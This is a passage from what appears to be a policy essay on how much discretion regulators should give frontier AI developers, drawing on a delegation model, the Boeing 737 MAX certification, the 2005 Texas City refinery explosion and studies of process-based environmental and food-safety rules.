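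Squared error treats deploying too widely and too narrowly as equally bad. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, the first mistake is probably far worse. Suppose that overshooting costs the regulator k times as much as undershooting by the same amount. A slightly higher cap then does harm when t is below the cap and good when t is above it, and these effects balance at a cap of

1 − b√k

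With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, as before, if overshooting and undershooting are equally harmful. If overshooting is ten times as harmful, the best cap falls to 0.37 and the best fixed level is 0.24. The average loss is then 0.40 under full discretion, 0.19 under the fixed level and 0.18 under the cap. If overshooting is 16 times as harmful, the best cap is 0.2. The firm always wants at least that much, so discretion adds nothing, even though full discretion was better than a fixed level with the same bias when the two mistakes were equally harmful.

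So how much freedom a developer should have depends on the type of harm as well as on the developer. A regulator could reasonably let a company decide how its chatbot handles medical questions but strictly limit the same company's release of a model that can design pathogens. The calculation assumes that the firm's bias, b, stays the same as the stakes rise. A firm that also fears the catastrophe will be more cautious, so b may shrink.

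### Adding time, rivals, auditors and money

In the worked example, one firm makes one decision, and the regulator knows the firm's bias. Real regulators deal with the same companies repeatedly, and a company that abuses its freedom may lose it. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) models a boss who handles a long series of investment projects, each proposed by a different employee. The boss can overrule any proposal, but gains by keeping a reputation for approving them within limits. Unlimited discretion is never the best choice. For small biases, the best arrangement is almost always a threshold, where the boss approves every project up to a certain size and decides on the larger ones herself.

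In their model, everyone finds out after each project what the right size would have been. Regulators trying to prevent rare catastrophes seldom get this information, because even a dangerous release will usually look fine afterwards. A developer can therefore build a reputation for caution without being cautious, and the regulator may have no grounds for reducing the developer's discretion until something goes badly wrong.

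The power to overrule can also deprive a boss of information, because employees who expect intervention may slant their recommendations. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The European Commission has something close to a veto over frontier models, since it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. By Dessein's reasoning, providers might report less openly as a result. But he weighs the lost information against ordinary errors, and a regulator may accept worse information in exchange for the power to stop a catastrophe.

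Audits help to the extent that the auditor can discover t. An auditor who could discover t half the time, before the firm acted, would halve the regulator's expected loss under any of these arrangements, while one who could only check the paperwork wouldn't reduce that loss. Rival firms could sometimes act as informal auditors, because they understand the technology and would benefit from exposing a competitor's exaggerations. They would be less useful if they all wanted the regulator to believe that frontier models are safe.

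Regulators are also unsure of the firm's bias, b. Laussel and Long (2019) studied a similar problem, in which voters don't know what a future politician will want, and found that the constitution should impose both a floor and a cap on policy. In the worked example, uncertainty about b lowers the best cap from 0.8, when b is known to be 0.2, to 0.72, when b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The cap is lower because the more biased firm does disproportionate damage, so the regulator has to guard against it even though this also restricts a firm it could have trusted.

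If the regulator knew b and could charge for deployment, it wouldn't need a cap. A charge of 2b per unit would lead an informed firm to choose exactly t. Liability for harm is one attempt at such a charge, but the judgment-proof problem weakens it.

### How different are a developer's interests?

Nobody has measured b for a frontier developer, so regulators can't use the cutoffs of 0.29 and 0.5 to decide how much discretion a real company should have. But they can ask what would make b larger or smaller.

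The main reason to think that a developer's interests are close to the public's is that its managers, staff and investors would also suffer in a catastrophe. They would be exposed to a pandemic like everyone else, and a company whose model had caused one would probably not survive the lawsuits and public reaction. Many safety researchers also chose their jobs because they worry about such outcomes.

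For some decisions, b might be negative. A company earns only part of the value its users get from a model but suffers much of the embarrassment if the model says something offensive, so it may restrict harmless uses more than the public would want. In that case a cap is unnecessary, and a floor might help.

Fear of ruin only partly aligns a company's interests with the public's. A company can lose only what it is worth, so an early release can be a good bet for it even if the expected harm to the public is greater than the profit. Its managers may dread a catastrophe as much as anyone and still approve the release.

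Competition probably makes the bias b larger. A developer that delays a release loses customers, and if a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay may not prevent much harm. A company that wanted every developer to wait might then be unwilling to wait alone. A limit that binds all developers would remove this part of the bias, whereas frameworks that each company writes for itself would not.

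Honest mistakes can have the same effect as bias. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each makes an unbiased estimate of t, with a typical error of 0.1. The most optimistic of the five will overestimate t by about 0.12 on average. If one wide release is enough to expose the public to the danger, the public faces an effective bias of 0.12.

The bias also depends on the decision. A developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model, so its interest in security is fairly close to the public's, at least against ordinary thieves. Their interests conflict more over when to release a model and how much to spend looking for dangers that might delay the release. Schuett and colleagues argue that the right level of detail can differ significantly from one requirement to another, and differences in the bias are a good reason for this. A regulator could let the developer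 choose most security measures but not decide when to release a model.

For release decisions, the arguments for a substantial bias seem stronger than those for a small one, which mostly show that developers want to avoid catastrophes. Developers can want that and still accept more risk than the public would.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a real example of delegation to a manufacturer that knew more than its regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new design meets its safety standards, but it has too few engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of these findings on its behalf. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they reported to it. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed its own unit of authorised employees.

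The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

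Boeing's bias is unusually easy to identify. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to tell airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each of Southwest Airlines' MAX aircraft if the pilots needed that training. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made the FAA more likely to require the training.

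The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

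A panel of international aviation authorities convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development and had not presented it as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its authorised employees. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

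The FAA had a fixed limit that might have prevented the crashes. Its rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing could not change this limit, but its own analysis largely determined whether the limit applied to MCAS. Its engineers rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, so the software could rely on one sensor.

One official review, by a committee the Transportation Secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. Congress took roughly this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still choose employees to act for the FAA, but the agency must approve them and give them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose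 safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

In the worked example's terms, the advisers and disclosure rules narrow the knowledge gap, and the penalties protect the authorised employees from the company's bias. The FAA also reduced Boeing's discretion directly. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft and gave the job to its own inspectors. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

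The FAA could take back these decisions because its inspectors knew how to make them and had detailed standards to apply. Two crashes less than five months apart had also shown that Boeing's assessment was wrong. An AI regulator that wanted to reduce a developer's discretion before a catastrophe would have to hire people who could make the developer's decisions, and justify the change without such proof.

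## Process safety rules and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

Since 1992, a process-based rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has required oil refineries and chemical plants to run a programme to manage the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had a hazard analysis, a system for reviewing changes, and regular audits. People still disagree about whether the rule failed or OSHA never properly enforced it.

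### The 1992 standard

Two disasters did much to bring about the rule. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in 1989. Congress then used the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to order OSHA to act. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) stated that the rule aimed to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or minimising their consequences.

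The rule applies to any process that holds more than a stated amount of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids. As with the computing threshold in California's AI law, a company may legally cross this line but takes on duties when it does. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out the duties in 14 elements:

- **Understanding the process:** process safety information; process hazard analysis.
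- **Running it:** operating procedures; training; contractors; permits for "hot work" such as welding.
- **Maintaining and changing it:** mechanical integrity (keeping equipment in working order); management of change; pre-startup safety review.
- **Responding and learning:** incident investigation; emergency planning; compliance audits.
- **Sharing information:** employee participation; trade secrets.

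The elements are meant to overlap, so that mistakes missed under one can be caught under another. Suppose a plant's staff want to install a larger pump. They must first have written information about the process, including safe upper and lower limits for things like temperature and pressure. Under the management-of-change element, they must consider how the pump would affect safety, revise the operating procedures and train the operators before anyone switches it on. If the change is large enough to alter the safety information, they must also do a pre-startup review.

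A team that includes someone with experience of the process must update the hazard analysis at least every five years, and the update should catch any danger the earlier review missed. If a release could reasonably have been catastrophic, the plant must start an investigation within 48 hours. Every three years, an audit must check whether the plant's procedures are adequate and whether people follow them.

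The company decides most of what goes into this system. It sets its own safe limits, chooses a hazard analysis method from a list or uses an equivalent, and decides which safeguards are sufficient. The hazard analysis must "address" where buildings stand, but the rule sets no minimum distance. The auditors can be the company's own employees. OSHA can inspect the documents, but the company doesn't need OSHA's approval to start operating the plant.

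The rule does set some requirements of its own. The plant must document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and must fix faulty equipment before using it again, or promptly if it can keep the operation safe in the meantime. Industry bodies usually write these engineering practices, so on many technical questions the rule is only as strict as their guidelines.

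### How the tower overflowed

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish companies. Its investigators interviewed 370 people about Texas City, and its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute.

The accident began in a unit that made ingredients for high-octane petrol. The unit had a 170-foot tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts by heating it. Operators normally kept only a few feet of liquid at the bottom. BP was restarting the tower after a month of maintenance.

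At 2:15 a.m. on March 23, an operator began to fill the tower. An alarm sounded about an hour later, when the liquid reached 7.6 feet. A backup alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but didn't. The level gauge could measure only the bottom 9 feet. When the operator stopped filling the tower, the gauge showed just under 9 feet, but the liquid had reached 13. He left before the end of his shift, and the next crew learned little from the brief note in the logbook.

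The day crew resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, partly because people had misunderstood each other about which storage tanks were full. An experienced supervisor left an hour later because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

For the next three hours, the gauge showed the level slowly falling while the tower filled. The gauge relied on the liquid's density, and technicians had not calibrated it for this liquid at its working temperature. Once the gauge was fully submerged, its reading dropped as the liquid warmed and became less dense. By 1:04 p.m., the gauge showed 7.9 feet, but the actual level was 158 feet. The window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years.

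When the operators finally opened the outlet, the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The liquid in the tower expanded and began to boil. At 1:14 p.m., it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside, and its weight forced open three relief valves near the bottom.

About 51,900 gallons went through the valves in six minutes. The valves led to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch emergency releases, topped by a tall stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold 22,800 gallons. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, but about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour. The drum's only high-level alarm had also failed. The engine of a pickup truck idling 25 feet away probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m.

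All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. They were there for maintenance on other units, and none was needed for the startup.

### Which elements should have caught it?

BP could have prevented the deaths at several points, most of which correspond to an element of OSHA's standard. The facts in the table come from the CSB report.

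| What went wrong | Relevant element | What BP or its predecessor did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody planned for the tower to overflow into the drum | Process hazard analysis | Studied the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and missed this each time | Done badly |
| The tower had no upper limit for liquid | Process safety information | Recorded only a pressure limit, which was out of date | Absent |
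| The gauge and alarms failed | Mechanical integrity | Put off repairing the gauge; signed off alarm checks that nobody had finished | Known and ignored; checks on paper only |
| Operators regularly overfilled the tower | Operating procedures | Certified the procedures every year without correcting them | On paper only |
| The drum was too small | Process safety information | Never completed a study of the relief system | Absent |
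| Ten trailers stood near the unit | Management of change | Reviewed one trailer, badly, and skipped the other nine | On paper for one; absent for nine |
| The drum had released flammable material before | Incident investigation | Investigated three of eight serious incidents | Mostly absent |
| Studies and repairs were overdue | Compliance audits | Found such problems in 2001 and 2004 | Done and ignored |

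The trailers are the clearest example of paper compliance. BP's checklist required reviewers to state whether a new trailer would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. The team reviewing the first trailer correctly answered yes, which required further analysis. None of them had been trained to do it, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Even a competent analysis could still have approved the trailer, because the rule required only a study for trailers within 350 feet. After the explosion, BP adopted zones where it banned occupied trailers.

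BP also skipped its pre-startup review, which would have required senior managers to confirm that the instruments worked and that unnecessary people had left the area. OSHA's standard requires this review only for new plants and significant modifications, but BP's stricter policy also required it for restarts after maintenance. The coordinator responsible for the area didn't know that the policy applied.

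The problems with the hazard analyses are harder to attribute to neglect alone, because BP and Amoco, which owned the refinery until they merged in 1999, carried out all three. The 1993 team treated the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A separate review of the relief system concluded that overfilling wasn't a credible danger because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. Yet neither study led anyone to classify these instruments as critical, so they didn't get the maintenance that would have made them reliable. Records showing that each study was completed would not have revealed this.

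The tower's history may also have reassured the operators. In 15 of its last 19 startups, including the one on March 23, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. The 14 earlier cases without an explosion were poor evidence of safety, because by the exact version of the rule of three they could rule out only a risk above about 19 percent per startup.

BP's first explanation put more weight on its workers. Its final internal report called their failure to follow procedures one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The procedure required them to fill the tower to a reading of 50 percent and let the outlet valve adjust itself. They departed from it because they knew from experience that too little liquid could damage the furnace. The procedure didn't explain the danger of too much liquid. Managers could have seen from computer records of earlier startups that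 the written procedure didn't match what people did.

### Injury rates and budgets

BP's managers measured safety at Texas City mostly by counting injuries. OSHA's standard injury rate covers events such as falls and cuts, and excludes deaths. A refinery can reduce it by giving workers better gloves and boots, but this does not prevent a tower from overflowing. In 2004, staff recorded 48,000 observations under a safe-behaviour programme that did not typically look at process safety.

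BP's refining managers told the chief executive that there had been "real advancements" in safety in 2004, but their report did not mention the three major accidents that had killed three people at Texas City that year. In the bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004, cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and the only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery's process safety group tracked more relevant figures, such as overdue repairs, but these didn't affect bonuses.

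The refinery's total maintenance spending fell 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut costs by a further 25 percent, and Texas City nearly did. The leader of another refinery refused to make the full cut because he considered it unsafe. This suggests managers had some freedom to resist, although BP's own review later found that people at Texas City usually accepted cuts without objecting.

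In 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the tower's unit as well. A flare burns off flammable gas safely. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager chose it. The explosion eventually cost more than $1.5 billion. Connecting the tower's unit to the flare might not have prevented the disaster, because the system would also have needed a drum large enough to hold the liquid. But the decision shows how managers can choose a small, definite saving over protection against an accident they don't expect.

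The CSB asked BP to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the 11-member panel, which reported in January 2007. It found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. BP had relied too much on injury rates, had not created a shared process safety culture, and had given its safety specialists too little influence over important decisions. Its board had not ensured that managers ran an effective process safety system.

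The panel's findings show that the problem went beyond one badly run unit, but they don't establish what caused the explosion. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, determining the cause was outside the panel's task. "Culture" can also be too easy an explanation after an accident, because investigators already know that the company's decisions ended badly. The case for blaming culture is stronger here than usual because BP had been warned beforehand. A 2002 study of the refinery, commissioned by BP, reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years.

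### What the regulator missed

OSHA had inspected Texas City several times before 2005, mostly after somebody had died, but did not identify the risk of a catastrophe. The CSB found that OSHA carried out very few comprehensive process safety inspections anywhere and had only a limited number of inspectors trained to do them. OSHA also chose which workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates, so it was relying on the same misleading figure as BP. The refinery's low rate helped to keep inspectors away.

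After the explosion, inspectors found 301 violations of the most serious type, in which an employer intentionally disregards the law or is plainly indifferent to it. BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest in OSHA's history at the time. OSHA still did not comprehensively inspect the refinery's other 29 process units, although the settlement required BP to hire an expert to audit its safety systems.

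OSHA had come close to dealing with the blowdown drums in 1992, when it cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place. It suggested a closed system with a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it two years later after Amoco stated that it had analysed the equipment under an industry guideline and that the hazard did not exist or had been corrected. OSHA had the right to check this analysis but never did. The CSB later found that the guideline did not cover the danger of an overfilled tower or of a large liquid release into a drum open to the air.

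### Two readings of the disaster

People who blame weak enforcement can point to the 301 violations. BP was breaking the rule, so the accident is weak evidence of what happens when companies obey it. Trained inspectors could have asked to see the relief study and found that it didn't exist, and they could have checked the alarm records against the alarms. They wouldn't have needed to know more about refining than the refinery's staff to do either.

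The other reading is that the rule's design made this kind of failure likely. It required the company to find its own hazards, and the company missed the most important one three times. It required audits, but the auditors reported to managers who had other priorities. An inspector who accepted the hazard analysis as adequate would have had no separate requirement to enforce for an automatic cutoff on the tower. A rule that works only with frequent expert inspections is a poor choice for a government that won't pay for them, even if it would work well under a better-funded agency.

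Weak enforcement seems to better explain the broken instruments, the missing study and the nine unreviewed trailers, while the design of the rule matters more for the drum. OSHA challenged drums of that type, but it had to argue about whether they were safe and eventually accepted the company's analysis. A rule that banned such drums from releasing flammable liquids into the air would have left less to argue about. Events after 2005 provide evidence for both explanations.

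### Inspections, fines and new rules

In June 2007, OSHA began a national programme of planned process safety inspections at refineries. In 2010, 18 years after OSHA issued the standard, Jordan Barab, then the agency's deputy head, told a Senate subcommittee that inspectors were finding widespread non-compliance, and that the same violations kept appearing at different refineries, including ones with the same owner. Inspectors should have found fairly few violations if the rule had been working without much enforcement. The findings support the view that few people had enforced the rule, but they also show that having to write plans had not been enough to make companies manage their hazards properly.

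Texas City suggests that larger fines would not have solved the problem. In October 2009, OSHA proposed another $87.4 million in penalties against BP, including about $56.7 million for failing to correct problems that the company had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed the penalties, then paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle the part about uncorrected problems and agreed in 2012 to pay about $13 million to settle most of the rest. BP had also pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act and paid a $50 million criminal fine.

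By 2009, BP had suffered a loss about 70 times as large as OSHA's original fine. If the inspectors were right, even that loss had not led BP to make all the required repairs. Money was probably not the only obstacle, since a large company can want to fix a refinery and still lack the staff, records or management to do it.

California drew a different lesson from a later accident at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. In August 2012, a corroded pipe burst there, and the resulting vapour cloud engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped before or soon after it caught fire. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. Chevron's own specialists had repeatedly recommended inspecting or replacing pipes of this kind, but the company's process had not led it to act on their advice.

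California's new process safety rule for refineries took effect in October 2017. It is still mainly process-based, but it gives companies much less discretion. A refinery must look for ways to remove a hazard before relying on alarms and procedures, and must use the safer options as far as feasible. It must study how its equipment corrodes or otherwise deteriorates, examine how staff cuts could affect safety before making them, and assess its safety culture. Under such a rule, BP would have had to explain in writing why connecting the drum to a flare wasn't feasible.

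It is too early to tell how well the California rule works. Serious fires broke out at refineries in Martinez in February 2025 and El Segundo in October 2025, so it has not eliminated major accidents. But with only a small number of refineries in the state, a few accidents in eight years can't show whether the rate has changed. (Researchers have had more success in measuring the effects of process-based rules on common harms.)

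The federal government has changed its rules much less. OSHA asked for comments on possible improvements in December 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. But OSHA's rule, as in force in August 2026, still has the same 14 elements, according to the eCFR. It sets no minimum distance for trailers, lets companies audit themselves, and doesn't require a search for safer designs. The Environmental Protection Agency, which has a parallel rule to protect people outside the plants, added some requirements for safer technology and independent audits in 2024. A year later, under a new administration, it announced it would reconsider them.

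Accidents like the one at Texas City have continued. In 2022, a naphtha fire killed two workers at a BP-operated refinery in Toledo, Ohio. In its report on that fire, the CSB listed Texas City among several earlier accidents it considered relevant, according to its *Investigation Digest* (2025).

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of the problems at Texas City could easily occur at an AI developer. BP restarted the tower with a faulty gauge because the repair did not fit the schedule. A developer with a launch date has a similar reason to release a model before finishing a difficult evaluation. If its safety framework says only that crossing a threshold leads to further review, then the threshold, like BP's 350-foot figure, helps only if someone does the review well and is willing to stop the release.

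Developers could also repeat the mistake made with injury rates. A company can count how often its chatbot insults users or gives wrong answers, and reward staff for reducing those numbers, but it would learn very little about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A regulator that used such counts to choose which companies to investigate would repeat OSHA's mistake of using injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect.

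Management of change may be even more important for AI than for refineries. The Texas City refinery reviewed between 1,500 and 2,000 changes a year, and its staff still missed some important ones. AI developers can change a model without building or moving anything, and an earlier safety evaluation may then no longer describe the model accurately.

The largest difference is in what people know about the hazard. Refinery engineers understood why an overfilled tower was dangerous, even if the people running the one at Texas City did not. One expert had studied 900 cases of malfunctioning towers. After a similar accident at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994, the British safety regulator had recommended a device that automatically stops the flow into a tower before it overfills. A technician could also have tested the gauge at Texas City against a known amount of liquid.

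AI developers have no equivalent of that known amount of liquid when they test for dangerous capabilities. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, and no physical measurement could show which was right. Developers also don't have decades of catastrophic accidents to learn from. A regulator can therefore be much more confident in ordering a refinery to install a flare than in ordering a developer to use a particular safeguard.

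This difference weakens the case for AI rules that copy the specific remedies that would have helped at Texas City. But it also means that BP's process failed under relatively favourable conditions, with a familiar hazard and good remedies available. An AI developer must run a similar process with much less to guide it, and an inspector will find it harder to notice that a hazard is missing from the analysis. However, because there are so few large developers, an AI regulator could at least examine each of them every year instead of waiting for an accident.

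## Measured effects of process rules on common harms

Texas City was one accident at one company, so it can't show what process-based rules do on average. Common harms provide better evidence because factories report their toxic releases every year and health officials count cases of food poisoning, which lets researchers compare companies that were required to plan with companies that weren't. The two studies that defenders of process-based rules cite most readily both found benefits, but other influences may explain some of those benefits.

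### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, 14 US states, including Massachusetts, began requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in these states with those elsewhere, using several years of data on just over 31,000 factories. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which larger factories must disclose how much of each listed chemical they release.

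Bennear needed the factories in other states for comparison because pollution was falling almost everywhere. Reported releases fell 37 percent nationally between 1988 and 1993, so if she had only compared releases before and after the planning laws, she might have credited the laws with a decline that would have happened anyway. She instead tested whether releases fell further at plants that had to plan than at plants that didn't, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

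Releases fell by nearly 60,000 pounds more at plants that had to plan than at comparable plants, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. The plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards. The laws didn't cap releases, and Massachusetts didn't require companies to carry out their plans. These results are the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do.

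### What else could explain the difference

States chose whether to pass these laws, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. A strong environmental movement might help pass a planning law and also put more pressure on polluters through lawsuits and protests. Between 1991 and 1997, the share of plants that cut their releases tended to be higher in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. A researcher who follows the same plants over time can allow for differences that stay constant, but not for new pressure that begins at about the same time as the law.

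Many states also offered factories help with reducing pollution. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied state programmes that mostly relied on technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, although some charged filing fees or penalised plants for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent on average. If states with planning laws also offered more help, Bennear's estimate may include some of its effect.

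Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge about preventing pollution spread from state to state, mainly between plants in the same industry. A company that discovers a cleaner process while writing a plan in New Jersey may use it in Ohio too. When comparison plants improve in this way, the study underestimates what the law achieved.

Reporting thresholds are another problem. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000. If a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases drop to zero, even though its real releases have hardly changed. Data that Massachusetts also collects on how much of each chemical its plants use suggest that, in the worst case, about 40 percent of the state's reported decline came from plants falling below the threshold. Planning laws could push more plants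 below the threshold because they encourage plants to use less of a chemical.

Better monitoring by regulators can also distort the figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that it may raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify what plants report. A plant that used to understate its releases might start reporting them honestly and appear to have become dirtier.

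A few very large plants can also shift an average like the 60,000-pound figure, since just 50 of the 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31 percent of all releases in 1999. The figure measures weight rather than danger, so a factory that switched to a smaller quantity of a more poisonous chemical would count as a success.

These problems are unlikely to explain the whole result, particularly since plants reported more source reduction as well as lower releases. But the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

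### Hazard planning for juice, meat and seafood

A 1996 *E. coli* outbreak from contaminated juice led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to propose that juice makers plan for hazards, much as meat plants already did. The FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) took effect in January 2002, but small businesses had until January 2003 to comply and very small ones until January 2004.

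*The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice. The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison using federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Minor and Parrett also found that the rule's benefits compared favourably with its estimated cost.

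However, the rule set a fixed numerical standard as well as requiring a process. Juice makers had to reduce the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, according to a food industry representative quoted by Just Food. A company can meet that standard by pasteurising its juice. Minor and Parrett therefore measured the combined effect of hazard planning and the standard, and the standard may account for most of that effect.

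The FDA had issued a separate rule in July 1998 that required warning labels on untreated juice, as Buzby and Crutchfield describe. The labels are a poor explanation for a sudden drop in illness after 2002, but they could explain a slower decline if shoppers gradually stopped buying untreated juice or producers started pasteurising it to avoid the label.

Illnesses from contaminated food also come in clusters, because one bad batch can make many people sick. A difference of about 500 illnesses a year could reflect a handful of outbreaks, and chance has much more influence on a handful of outbreaks than on 500 separate illnesses.

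The government paired hazard planning with pathogen standards for meat, as it did for juice. If contamination fell, it would be hard to tell which measure caused the drop.

Some critics think hazard planning in food has achieved very little. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that tends to be sceptical of regulation, argued in a comment on a later FDA rule that two earlier hazard-planning rules had been ineffective. Its *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* calls hazard-planning rules a failure in all three industries that had them. Those industries were presumably seafood, meat and juice. If so, its verdict on juice conflicts with Minor and Parrett's estimate.

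The Mercatus Center's argument is more persuasive for seafood. The main hazard was raw shellfish, especially contaminated oysters from the Gulf of Mexico. The method requires a point in production where the company can control the hazard, and oysters had no such point. A duty to plan can make a company use a remedy it has neglected, but it is much less useful when the company has none.

### Accidents and offshore drilling

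Evidence about accidents is harder to interpret. Coglianese and Nash summarise research by Paul Kleindorfer on nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 US chemical facilities. He found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all influenced accident and injury rates. This helps explain why some plants have more accidents than others, but we can't infer from it how many accidents there would have been without the federal planning rules.

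Offshore drilling shows how difficult it can be to measure the effect of a process rule. Many contractors subject to the US rule requiring safety management systems also work in countries that have had similar requirements for years. The National Academies give the example of a multinational based in the United Kingdom, for which it would be difficult to tell whether the US rule had changed anything important. A researcher who compared such a company before and after the rule might find no effect even if safety management systems prevented many accidents.

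Some evidence comes from programmes that encouraged better management but were not required by law. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those plants reported more progress on energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at plants without such systems. The two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. The survey relied on managers to assess their own plants.

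Another programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency set up with the metal finishing industry in 1998, had a limited effect at best, according to the researcher who studied it. About 300 firms joined and could show that they polluted less than in 1992, but many of the improvements had happened before the programme started. An AI company could similarly wrongly credit a new law with safety measures it had already adopted, or encourage others to do so.

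Coglianese and Nash concluded that the effects of management-based strategies ranged "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". They thought such strategies deserved more use but were unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese later recommended process-based rules as the main approach to AI. The two positions are compatible because he thinks regulators have fewer good alternatives for AI than for pollution, but his case for AI rules can't rest on a strong record of such rules elsewhere.

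### Do the effects last?

The National Academies warn that the effects of process-based rules may be hard to sustain, citing Bennear's study among others. Companies tend to deal with the easier problems first, and after that the annual plan may become mere paperwork for at least some of them.

Other effects may take years to appear. Participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised noted that information from a plan has to reach the engineers who design products and processes, and they may not be able to use it until the next redesign. A study that ends early could therefore miss some benefits or backsliding. Minor and Parrett's data end in 2008, about five years after the last juice makers had to comply, so the rule's longer-term effect is unknown.

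AI developers redesign their products much more often than chemical plants do. This might keep planning useful for longer, since each new model brings new problems and probably some new cheap fixes. It could also make planning more routine, if staff must complete the same assessment every few months and nothing goes wrong.

### What carries over to AI

These studies support the claim that required planning can change conduct. An AI law could plausibly lead developers to run evaluations they would otherwise have skipped, fix security weaknesses they hadn't looked for, or write down who has the authority to stop a release. Developers are most likely to make such changes when they are inexpensive or also help the developer. Many of the conference participants believed that the largest environmental improvements depend on big investments or a different business strategy, and they doubted that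 management requirements alone would produce either. Holding back a profitable model is more like changing a business strategy than making a minor repair.

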